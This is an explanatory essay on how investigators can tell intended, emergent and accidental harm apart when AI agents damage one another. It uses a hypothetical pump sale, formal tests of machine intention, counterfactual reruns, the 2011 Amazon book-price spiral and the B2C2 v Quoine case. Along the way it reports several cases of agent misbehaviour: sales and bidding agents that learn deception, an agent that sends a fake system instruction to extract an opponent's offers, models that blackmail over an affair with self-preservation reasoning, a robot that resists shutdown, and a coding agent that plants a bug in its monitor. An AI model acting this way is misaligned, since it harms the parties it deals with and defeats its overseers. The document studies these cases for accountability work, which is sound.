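# Telling adversarial from accidental harm when AI agents damage one another

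## What counts as intended, emergent and accidental harm between AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. Companies use agents to set prices, trade shares, probe software for weaknesses and negotiate contracts, and the other party increasingly uses one too. Sometimes these dealings cost one side money or damage its computer system. A court, a regulator, an insurer or the engineer on duty then has to decide whether a person intended the harm, whether it arose from what the agents had learned or how they reacted to one another, or whether something broke.

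Walmart began using an automated negotiator for supplier contracts in 2022, as Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, and Maersk and Vodafone now use AI agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which agents built on the company's Claude models traded its employees' belongings. They struck 186 deals for 69 people, worth just over 4,000 dollars, and no human approved any of them. In parallel trial runs, some employees got a weaker model, which sold a broken bicycle for 38 dollars when a stronger one got 65 from the same buyer. The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. A bad bargain between agents is therefore weak evidence of intended harm on its own, because one agent may just bargain better than the other.

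### One loss with four possible histories

In a hypothetical case, a supplier of industrial pumps uses a sales agent and a factory uses a purchasing agent. Each company is its agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is whoever sets the agent running on a task, which for the sales agent is the supplier's sales department. The developer is whoever built the model or program, probably an AI company that knows nothing about either firm. The principal and operator are often the same organisation, but they differ if, for example, the supplier hires a contractor to run its sales agent.

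The factory's purchasing agent asks several times in one morning for a quotation on a batch of pumps that normally costs 500,000 dollars. In its last reply, the supplier's sales agent says that stock is short and the price is 600,000 dollars. The purchasing agent accepts. A month later the factory finds out that the supplier's warehouse was full that day. The factory has lost 100,000 dollars, and its only records of the deal are some emails, a quotation and an order.

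Perhaps the supplier's sales manager ordered the deception by writing in the agent's instructions that it should tell customers there was a shortage whenever that would raise the price.

An agent may also learn to deceive when its manager asked only for better margins. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports something close to this in the laboratory. Two language models wrote competing sales pitches for electronics, 20 simulated customers picked the better pitch, and each model was trained on the winners. Misrepresentation appeared even under explicit instructions to stay truthful. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent in one model and, under a variant of the training, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent in the other. Those shares are small, but a sales agent may write thousands of messages. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026)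 shows a similar drift without retraining. Its bidding agents rewrote their own instructions after seeing how a bidding session had gone, and became more deceptive without any push in that direction. But even before any rewriting, and with no mention of deception in the instructions, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round sessions.

Two sensible rules may also have reinforced each other. Suppose the sales agent counts every enquiry as demand, and reports a shortage and raises the price once forecast demand exceeds stock, while the purchasing agent responds to a rising price by enquiring again, for a larger quantity, before it rises further. Each enquiry raises the forecast and each price rise prompts another enquiry, so by noon the sales agent is reporting a shortage while the warehouse is full.

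Or the warehouse data feed failed overnight and showed forty pumps instead of four thousand, and the sales agent passed the figure on.

The ordered deception is intended harm, also called adversarial harm, because a person aimed at it, as an end or as a means. The learned deception and the two rules are emergent harm, which no person aimed at but which follows systematically from what agents learned or how they interact. The broken feed is accidental harm, which comes from a fault, mistake or misconfiguration that served no one's goal, including the agent's. The supplier did gain from the broken feed, but it gains in every version of the story, and a feed that misreports stock could as easily have sold pumps the supplier did not have. Repairing the feed ends the false shortage, whereas in the emergent cases the next customer is likely to get the same email as long as the learned habit or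 the two rules stay in place.

Other papers classify harm differently. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) considers only the operator's intent. Its "unintentional harm" therefore includes both a customer-retention agent that discovers guilt-laden messages and escalates into harassment, and a misconfigured price monitor that floods somebody's server. That is enough for the paper's purpose of tracing an agent to an account, but it groups behaviour an agent developed with a configuration error. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reserves "emergent" for behaviour that arises from interaction and that no individual agent's design intends, which would leave out a single sales agent that learned to lie. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. These categories do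 not separate failures by intent, since two firms may have ordered their agents to collude or the agents may have begun colluding without instruction.

Investigators cannot apply any classification scheme on the first day. AI Investigations, an open reference site for people who examine AI incidents, treats the classification as a result of the investigation, because the dispute is usually about whether an agent acted, was a tool or was itself under attack.

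### Two questions inside "was it deliberate?"

People who ask whether a harm was deliberate usually treat two questions as one. The first is whether any person intended the harm. The second is whether the agent chose the act because of the outcome it would bring, regardless of what any person wanted. If it did, it had agent-level intention, which doesn't imply that it is conscious. For example, a chess program that gives up a bishop because the exchange wins a queen has chosen the move for its result, whether or not it has a mind.

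The answers vary independently, as the pump sale shows:

| | The agent chose the false claim for its result | The agent did not choose it for its result |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intended the harm** | The manager orders the agent to bluff, and it picks the shortage story because that raises the price | The manager types a false figure into the stock database, and the agent passes it on |
| **No person intended the harm** | The manager asks for better margins, and the agent claims a shortage because such claims raise prices | The two rules feed on each other, or the warehouse feed fails |

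In the bottom left cell, the supplier can truthfully tell the factory that no one at the company intended the harm, and the factory can truthfully reply that the agent caused it deliberately, since the supplier is talking about its staff's intent and the factory about the agent's. In the top right cell, which is easy to overlook, a person is committing fraud through an agent whose own conduct is blameless by any test.

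Learned deception can fall outside the bottom left. Training like El and Zou's rewards whatever wording wins, so a model could learn to write "only a few left" out of habit, regardless of the stock figure and without expecting any effect on the buyer. That would be emergent harm without agent-level intention. One way to tell is to change the incentive and see whether the behaviour changes. If the agent still claims a shortage when the price is fixed and the claim can gain it nothing, habit becomes a more plausible explanation. Computer scientists have turned such comparisons into formal definitions of intention.

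### What the law asks about a person's mind

Legal rules on whether harm was intended are mostly about people. Many require a mental element, which is a particular state of mind in the person who caused the harm. The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, defines four such states of mind.

- **Purpose**: causing the result is the person's conscious object, as with the manager who orders the false shortage.
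- **Knowledge**: the person is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, as with a manager who has read that the agent invents a shortage on every large order and leaves it running.
- **Recklessness**: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as with a manager who hears a specific warning about misleading claims and skips the test.
- **Negligence**: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not, in a gross departure from reasonable care.

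The Code defines "person" to include a human being and, where relevant, a corporation or association, but it does not list programs. An agent's own choice of the act therefore does not directly satisfy any of these elements.

Only purpose corresponds neatly to intended harm. Emergent or accidental harm can involve knowledge, recklessness or negligence, so showing that nobody meant the harm rarely settles the legal question. Where a rule requires knowledge of a fact, declining to look doesn't protect a manager who is aware of a high probability that the fact exists. The Model Penal Code treats that awareness as knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact does not exist. The classification can also change over time. If the sales manager learns in March that the agent invents shortages, and keeps it running because the margins are good, the harm done in February was emergent, but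 the harm done in April is much harder to describe as unintended.

### Reading an agent's records

The emails could not show which of the four histories of the pump sale was true. A transcript, the record of one agent run with its inputs, actions and results, would show much more. An order to deceive would appear among the sales agent's instructions. A failed feed would appear as a wrong stock figure that the agent read just before it wrote the email. If the agent had learned to deceive, the transcript would show a correct figure followed by a false email, with no instruction that explained the difference. An investigator would need both companies' transcripts to see the full interaction between the two rules. If the manager had falsified the stock database, the transcript would look exactly as it would after a failed feed, so the investigator would also need the database's change history.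 Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, because an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

The transcript may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that it writes before it acts or answers. This seems the obvious place to look for agent-level intention, and *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines how often intent can be found there. The researchers studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses through a simulated year. The agents were told to be profitable and, as far as the researchers could check, their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. By the researchers' main classification, 12.6 per cent of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat.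 The agent's reasoning was available for 218 of these and confirmed the intent in 33, mostly proposals to collude. It did not confirm intent for any of the 131 false factual claims in that set. The reasoning behind another 69 emails, which looked clean, showed knowing misrepresentation. The researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so the true counts may well be higher.

Their attempt to rule out confusion had mixed results. The agents could have checked all 137 of their false claims about payments against a bank ledger, and in 73 per cent of cases they had read that ledger within the previous simulated day. Careless use of information would explain this as well as lying would. For 70 false claims about goods supposedly handed over, the agents had no tool that could check them, and Li and colleagues could not tell a bad memory from a misrepresentation. The simulator logged every event,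 and the factory in the example will get far less information from its supplier. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute, because AI Investigations regards what a model writes about its own motives as an artifact, not testimony.

An outsider can also cause harm deliberately through the material an agent reads. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in that material so that the agent acts for someone else. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the British cyber security agency NCSC, this works because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In the negotiation contest that MIT Sloan describes, an agent named Inject+Voss sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to best and final, with an assurance that it would not see the answers. It then used the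 answers to bargain. If a purchasing agent overpays after reading such a message, Chocron and colleagues would count the harm as unintentional because the agent's operator did not intend it. But whoever wrote the message may well have intended the loss. The question of whether a person intended the harm therefore has to cover everyone who could have touched the agent's inputs, as well as its operator.

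### The book-price spiral of 2011

Programs can drive each other to absurd results with no language model involved. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen wrote in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a colleague had gone to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new ones. Profnath's price was $1,730,045.91, and Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* lists bordeebook's as $2,198,177.95.

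Eisen first took this for a joke, but both sellers had thousands of customer ratings, and when he reloaded the page over the following days he found a pattern too exact for a prankster. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent (0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268), so they doubled about every three days. Ten rounds from 2,198,177.95 dollars give the peak of 23,698,655.93 dollars, which the listing reached on 18 April.

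The next day profnath's price dropped to 106.23 dollars and bordeebook's followed to 134.97. That is again 1.2706 times as much, so bordeebook's pricing rule was evidently still running. Climbing from 134.97 dollars to the peak takes about 51 rounds, so if the spiral began near an ordinary price, it had run for about seven weeks before anyone stepped in.

Each rule made some business sense. The seller profnath presumably had the book and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book, relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a markup to cover buying a copy elsewhere. He inferred this from the prices, since he had neither seller's code nor their account of it. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule settles on a price after one step. Together, the rules push prices up indefinitely whenever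 the product of their two factors exceeds 1. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent would have been enough.

On the available evidence, the answer to both questions in the grid is no. A seller gains nothing from a price that no one will pay, and judging by their behaviour, the programs multiplied a number without accounting for the consequences. The spiral counts as emergent and not accidental because both programs apparently worked as written, and this raised the prices every day. The sellers may still have been careless, since neither program had a price ceiling, or what Eisen calls a "sanity check".

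The paperback's 23-million-dollar price was obviously wrong, even without a transcript, but a smaller distortion would have been harder to spot. One round of these two rules raises the price by more than the 20 per cent that the factory overpaid for its pumps, and a buyer who saw the price at that stage would have had little reason to suspect anything. Eisen also noticed that anyone who had worked out the multipliers could predict the sellers' next prices to five significant digits, and he and his friends soon began thinking of ways to exploit that. A trader who did so would have added human intent to a process that had none, possibly without changing any listed price.

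## Formal tests for whether a machine agent meant an outcome

The two book-pricing programs only multiplied a number, so few people would suspect either of aiming for a 23-million-dollar paperback. A sales agent built on a language model is harder to judge. It may have falsely claimed a shortage of pumps to raise the price, out of habit, or because it misread the stock figure, and the email would look the same in each case. Computer scientists have tried to settle such cases by asking what the agent would have done if the outcome had not depended on its choice.

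### Means and side effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put this idea into mathematics. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its act if it would not have acted that way had the act made no difference to the outcome. Applying the definition requires the agent's beliefs, written as probabilities, and its utility, a number for how much it prefers one result to another. One then supposes that the outcome will happen anyway and recalculates what the alternatives are worth. If *a* is the act, *b* an alternative and EU the expected utility, the agent intended the outcome when

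EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with the outcome fixed as *a* would have left it)

and when fixing any smaller part of the outcome would leave *b* worse than *a*.

Suppose the sales agent's utility is the price in thousands of dollars. Inventing a shortage gives it a utility of 600, and an honest quotation gives it 500. If the factory were going to pay 600,000 dollars regardless of the email, an honest quotation would also give 600 and the agent would gain nothing by lying, so it intended the higher price. Now suppose news of the shortage also makes the factory postpone a repair. If the factory were going to postpone the repair anyway, lying would still give 600 and honesty 500, so the agent would still lie. The postponement is a side effect. The agent places no value on the factory's false belief in a shortage either, but if the factory were going to hold that belief anyway, the agent could get 600 without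 lying. It therefore intended the belief too, as a means of getting the higher price.

The same difference appears in the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. They would pull the lever even if the person on the side track were going to survive, so the death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. The collision is then the means of saving the five, so whoever pulls the lever intends it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means to one's chosen end.

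Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the definition with machine-learning systems in mind. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been doomed anyway, but not if the insurer had been going to pay anyway. In another example, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being switched off because it has to keep running to reach the coffee. It intends to stay on, although nobody gave it that goal. Emergent harm can arise in this way when an agent with a harmless task finds a harmful means of completing it.

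The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent and leaves out side effects, even those the agent was almost certain would happen. Bob knew that the car would burn. In the Model Penal Code's terms, he acted with purpose towards the insurance money and with knowledge towards the car. He could therefore still be guilty of an offence that requires only knowledge, even if he did not intend to destroy the car under this definition.

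Asking whether an agent would have acted without a particular outcome fails as a test of intent when the agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch and would gain equally from either death. If one of them had been going to die anyway, he would still have planted the bomb to kill the other, so neither death seems intended when considered alone. The formal definition avoids this by holding both deaths fixed together. It also requires that no smaller set of outcomes pass the same test, which excludes anything unnecessary, such as damage to the table. A sales agent with targets for both margin and volume would need to be tested the same way.

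Ward and colleagues also correct how an older definition of intention handles luck. A video app's algorithm earns its reward whenever the user watches, and sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends to keep the user watching only when the user is asleep, because that is its best possible result, even though it cannot put anyone to sleep. The newer definition counts an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice made the difference.

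### How far an agent steered towards the harm

Some older programs stored their goals explicitly, so an investigator could read the intentions in the code. Modern agents learn from data and have no such list. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, therefore look only at what an agent does and how likely that makes the harm. They compare the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an act in each situation, with every other policy it could have followed. P_max is the highest chance of the harm under any policy, P_min is the lowest, and P_ag is the chance under the agent's own policy. The difference P_max − P_min, which they call the scope of agency, measures how much the agent could affect the result. How far it steered towards the harm is the intention quotient:

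(P_ag − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the chance that the factory overpays would be 0.10 if the sales agent did everything to prevent it, 0.90 if the agent did everything to bring it about, and 0.85 as the agent actually behaved. The agent's scope is 0.80, and it raised the chance 0.75 above the minimum, so the quotient is 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94. If the chance could only vary between 0.48 and 0.52, perhaps because the factory's budget decides the price, no quotient would support a finding of intent. Even an agent at the top of that range would have raised the chance of harm by only four percentage points over the minimum, and an error of two points in estimating P_ag would change the quotient by 0.5.

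Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated collision between a car and a pedestrian, on a slippery street where a parked truck blocked the view. They required a scope of at least 0.5 for any finding, along with a quotient of at least 0.75 for evidence of intent or at most 0.25 for evidence against it. The original collision had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, because no driver could have done much on that road, so it supported no finding. The program then added variations, five at a time, that made the road more or less slippery, removed the truck or changed how careful the pedestrian was. After 20 variations, the average scope reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which was enough for evidence of intent.

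They then compared this driver with two others. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, explains how they differed.

| Driver | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic: hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Reckless: ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
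| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

The three drivers were hardly distinguishable in the original collision, but a single variation with a clear view and a dry road was enough to tell them apart. However, Cano Córdoba wrote the opportunistic driver and the collision by hand for the demonstration and wrote the other two drivers to a known design, so the method recovered answers its inventors already knew. The thesis acknowledges that a fuller test would compare the scores with people's judgements of intent. It also interprets a middling quotient as a sign of recklessness or negligence. That fits the second driver, but legal recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk, and a quotient of 0.53 does not show what the driver was aware of.

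The thresholds were also arbitrary. Cano Córdoba suggests setting them in advance to match the standard of proof. They would be higher for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim, where the claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not.

A high quotient also does not distinguish a means from a side effect. By lighting the fire, Bob raises the chance that Alice's car burns from roughly 0 to 1, so he scores about 1 for an outcome he had no interest in. The book-pricing program of the seller profnath would also score 1. Given its rival's rule, its own rule was certain to produce a price in the tens of millions if nobody stepped in, and holding its price fixed would have prevented that. Other scenarios correct both results. If Alice had parked down the street, Bob would have burned the garage and left the car alone, and against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's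 program would have settled after one step. An investigator therefore has to look for scenarios in which the agent can achieve its supposed goal without causing the harm. The automatic procedures in the 2023 paper keep only variations that still end in the harm, so an expert would have to propose these scenarios.

### Rerunning a language model with one fact changed

A language model doesn't come with a table of utilities or a list of policies, so Ward and colleagues offer a version of their definition that needs only behaviour. Under this version, an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this matches the definition based on beliefs and preferences if the agent always makes the best choice under any change of circumstances, and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so. No language model meets these conditions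 exactly, but they argue that GPT-4, which they tested, came close enough for the method to be useful.

In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin. The model told the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The model had therefore given its first answer partly to get the user to seek help. In another trial, the researchers told the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, and continued if the user had said "apple" instead. Each trial compares single replies, which is weak evidence about a program that may answer differently the next time.

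An investigator could do the same with the pump sale by rerunning the sales agent from the moment before its last email. The investigator would keep the instructions, messages and stock figure the same, but add that a signed contract already fixes the price at 600,000 dollars. The agent would then gain nothing by claiming a false shortage. The wording will vary from run to run, so the investigator should count how often the agent claims a shortage rather than compare phrasing. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) argues for this kind of comparison because a language model's actions are often implicit in its text, so a word-by-word comparison can miss what the agent did.

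The result is a rate, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a lie on one run and an honest quotation on the next. For example, the agent might claim a shortage in 82 of 100 reruns with nothing changed, in 80 when the added contract fixes only the delivery date, and in 9 when it fixes the price. The delivery contract is a control, and it shows that mentioning a contract makes little difference by itself. The drop to 9 is strong evidence that the agent usually lies for the money. It cannot prove that the email the factory received was one of those lies, since roughly one in nine of the original claims (9 out of 82) might have appeared with no money at stake. That doubt would matter little to a court that asks what is more likely than not.

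Small changes in behaviour take more reruns to detect than large ones. CHIVE, a method that Anthropic published in 2026 for finding which changes to a prompt alter a model's behaviour, starts from 30 responses to each prompt. A behaviour that occurs half the time can easily appear in anything from a third to two thirds of 30 runs. Thirty runs are therefore enough to detect a fall from 82 per cent to 9, but not one from 50 per cent to 40. Anthropic also asked other AI agents to predict whether a given change would affect the model, and gave some of them tools for reading its internal activity. The agents with these tools did no better than an agent that saw only the transcript. For this task, then, an investigator who has the transcript and can run the model may not be at much of a disadvantage without access to its internals.

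Reruns could also supply rough figures for the intention quotient. The investigator would instruct the same model to make a simulated factory overpay by any means, then to prevent overpayment, and compare both overpayment rates with the original agent's. The true range may be wider, because the investigator may not have found the most and least harmful policies possible.

Control runs are essential because a language model can change course for very slight reasons. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted models that were choosing moves on a grid and inserted one sentence into their reasoning, saying that the model's current second choice was the correct move. They looked at 201 cases in which that move differed from the one the model eventually made. The model's preference switched to the inserted move every time it had given its eventual move a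 probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or above. The sentence changed nothing about the grid or what the model stood to gain. To learn about an agent's goals, an investigator should therefore change the facts it faces and leave its reasoning alone.

Editing a model's reasoning can show whether a stated motive affected its decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone over an affair. The models' reasoning included statements about their own survival, an apparent motive. The researchers repeatedly removed these statements and let the models continue. The statements were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, and their effect on the decision to blackmail was close to zero. The paper concludes that they are more like after-the-fact rationalisations, and that the decision comes from noticing the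 leverage and planning to use it. That conclusion may go too far, because a threat of shutdown could influence a model that never mentions it. A more direct test would be to tell the model that it will keep running whatever it does, then count how often it resorts to blackmail.

### The agent's beliefs and the investigator's model

Applying any of these tests requires deciding what the possible outcomes are, and that decision can change the answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the loop version of the trolley problem. If the collision and the death are modeled as separate events, whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If they are modeled as a single event, the death that stops the trolley, the same person intends the death. The pump sale has the same ambiguity. The supplier's lawyer could argue that the agent intended its own side's gain and that the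 factory's loss was a side effect, because the agent would have been just as happy with money from elsewhere. The factory's lawyer could reply that the 100,000 dollars is one sum that moved from one account to another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single event is appropriate when the person cannot even imagine the collision without the death. By that standard the factory has the better argument, since an agent bargaining over a price can gain from it only if the buyer pays.

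Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress her if it was another job at the same pay. Similarly, the false shortage looks like a way to make a sale if the alternative is sending no quotation, and like a way to raise the price if the alternative is sending an honest quotation. In the car study, the researchers excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. If they had allowed these policies, a car could have avoided most collisions by never setting off, and P_min would have been lower.

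The probability test is harder to apply when an agent's beliefs are false. Cano Córdoba describes a car whose camera confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs. The car accelerates to 80 in every 30 zone, so the test finds evidence of deliberate speeding, although the car is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that for other road users the fault is functionally equivalent to intentional speeding, because it happens systematically. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but not to call the speeding deliberate. Any resulting crash would be accidental harm, and the remedy is a better camera. Similarly, a sales agent that trusts a broken stock feed would score high on overpayment while reporting what it read. Rerunning the agent with the correct stock figure would show whether it was honest, because an honest agent would stop claiming a shortage.

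Sometimes a change made to test for intent also alters what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. They give two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the added sentence named the explosive, or it may have recognised them all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. A further run could name C-4 in the prompt without mentioning the user's knowledge. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would explain the refusal.

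Confusion is a serious possibility in real cases. *Why did my model do that* considers a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The bug looks like sabotage but may be a mistake, which would call for a different response. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour by AI models, they have mostly found benign explanations. *Model Incrimination* proposes that investigators begin by listing possible causes of the behaviour, and provides six simulated environments for practice. An investigator who starts with only one hypothesis can easily choose a rerun that would give the same result if a different hypothesis were true.

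### When a rerun is not the same event

Even a careful rerun happens after the event, under different conditions. The operator may have updated the model, the websites the agent visited may have changed, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it did with real money at stake. Agents also act in long sequences in which each step affects the next. Ziyu Yao NLP Lab's *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* warns that such sequences offer no stable baseline for comparison, and that a failure may begin well before it becomes visible. If the sales agent decided to claim a shortage in its second message, restarting it just before its last message would test only whether it sticks to that claim.

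The other party's replies also complicate the test. An honest second message from the sales agent might have led the purchasing agent to order at once, ending the negotiation there. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), which studies AI agents that control telecommunications networks and similar systems, makes the general point that a changed instruction alters both the agent's decision and the environment's response, so a reliable answer has to model both. For the pump sale, this means rerunning the factory's agent as well or limiting the conclusion to a single message. Restarting from several points in the transcript would help show where the false story began.

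These tests require access that the injured party rarely has. In July 2026, after AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed independent investigations of misbehaving agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without such access, the factory would depend on the supplier or its AI company to run the tests, and both have an interest in the result.

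### Whether a machine can intend anything

Many researchers are reluctant to speak of machine intentions. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warns against describing AI systems with words like "believes", "knows" and "intends". *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of the 12 models it tested. The paper attributes this to the models' recombining what people have written about survival, and denies that any model wants to live. The legal writers Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in an article that *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) cites, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions.

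Defenders of formal tests reply that the tests require only goal-directed behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls Ward and colleagues' definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic". If a sales agent claims a shortage only when doing so raises the price, the effect on the price explains the claim, whether or not the agent experiences wanting money. The complaint about self-preservation language does not affect this argument, because the test does not rely on what an agent writes about its motives.

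However, a definition this broad also includes some very simple devices. A thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm, so by the behavioural test it intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and say that attributing intent becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. That seems right for practical purposes. Calling the thermostat's behaviour intentional adds nothing to a description of its switch. But if a sales agent can no longer raise the price by mentioning stock levels, it might invent a rival buyer instead, so knowing that it aims for a higher price helps to predict what it will do next.

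Finding that an agent meant an outcome does not make it blameworthy or clear the people around it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* attributes intention to the people who develop and use an AI system, and holds each of them responsible for what they intended, knew or should have known at their own stage. They remain responsible, it argues, even when one AI model is used to train or supervise another. This view is compatible with finding that an agent chose to lie because of what the lie would achieve.

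## A trading program that profited from another program's fault

Singapore's courts have had to decide what a company knew about trades that two programs made while nobody was watching, and they did so by asking what the programmer had known. The trades took place in April 2017. The fullest account of them is the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019).

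Quoine, a Singapore company, ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making on it, which means constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its market-making program took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, was also a market-maker and traded on 15 exchanges. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written nearly all of its software. The software ran day and night, but he and his co-founder monitored the trades only in business hours.

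### From a password change to a forced purchase

On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders in the ether-bitcoin market. The alert that would have reported the failure was off. Older orders stayed on the exchange, and traders slowly used them up. By late evening on 19 April, few offers to sell ether were left.

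This affected two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine, a trading firm called Pulsar and a Mr Yu Tomita. The exchange kept checking whether they could repay by calculating the cost of buying the ether back from its current sellers. With the cheap offers gone, that cost rose, although nothing unusual had happened to ether elsewhere. The exchange's software therefore classed the borrowers' collateral as too small. At 11.31 pm it began buying ether on Pulsar's behalf at the best available price, with no upper limit.

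The first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the normal rate. They exhausted Quoine's remaining orders, and the next offers, mostly from other traders, ranged from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. At 11.52 pm B2C2's program offered ether at 10 and 9.99999 bitcoin. Nobody was offering it for less, so the exchange bought it. Mr Tomita's forced purchases followed. In all, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the normal rate. At the conversion rates in B2C2's own software, it received $3.7 million for ether worth about $15,500.

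Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange had no check for this and debited more than 3,000. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Lozada, admitted at trial that this was a design flaw. He had cancelled the trades the day after they were made. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible".

### Why the program asked for ten bitcoin

B2C2's program normally set its prices by reading the best 20 price levels on each side of the market, ignoring very small orders. In an empty market, it would have had nothing to calculate from and would have stopped. Boonen wanted it to run unsupervised, so he had it always add invented prices, which he called deep prices, to its internal market data. In April 2017 these were 10 bitcoin per ether for selling and 0.00001 for buying, so far from the real market that they ordinarily led to no trades.

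The selling price was at first close to infinity and later about 50 bitcoin. Boonen reduced it to 10 in June 2016. He explained that B2C2 now traded many pairs of currencies, some of them volatile, and needed a separate figure for each. A price of 50 was so extreme that it would rarely work as a safeguard, and an exchange might reject it. If an order at the deep price went through, he wanted terms that B2C2 "would not regret".

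Quoine argued that the deep price was a trap. The suspicion was reasonable, since some traders build programs to exploit other programs. Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, found three pieces of evidence for it. First, when he simulated an empty market, the program sent its sell order but not its buy order, which fell below a minimum size, and nothing capped the bitcoin a sale could bring in. Second, the cut from 50 to 10 had made exchanges less likely to reject the order. Third, B2C2 had changed its software's settings on 13 April, the day Quoine's program failed.

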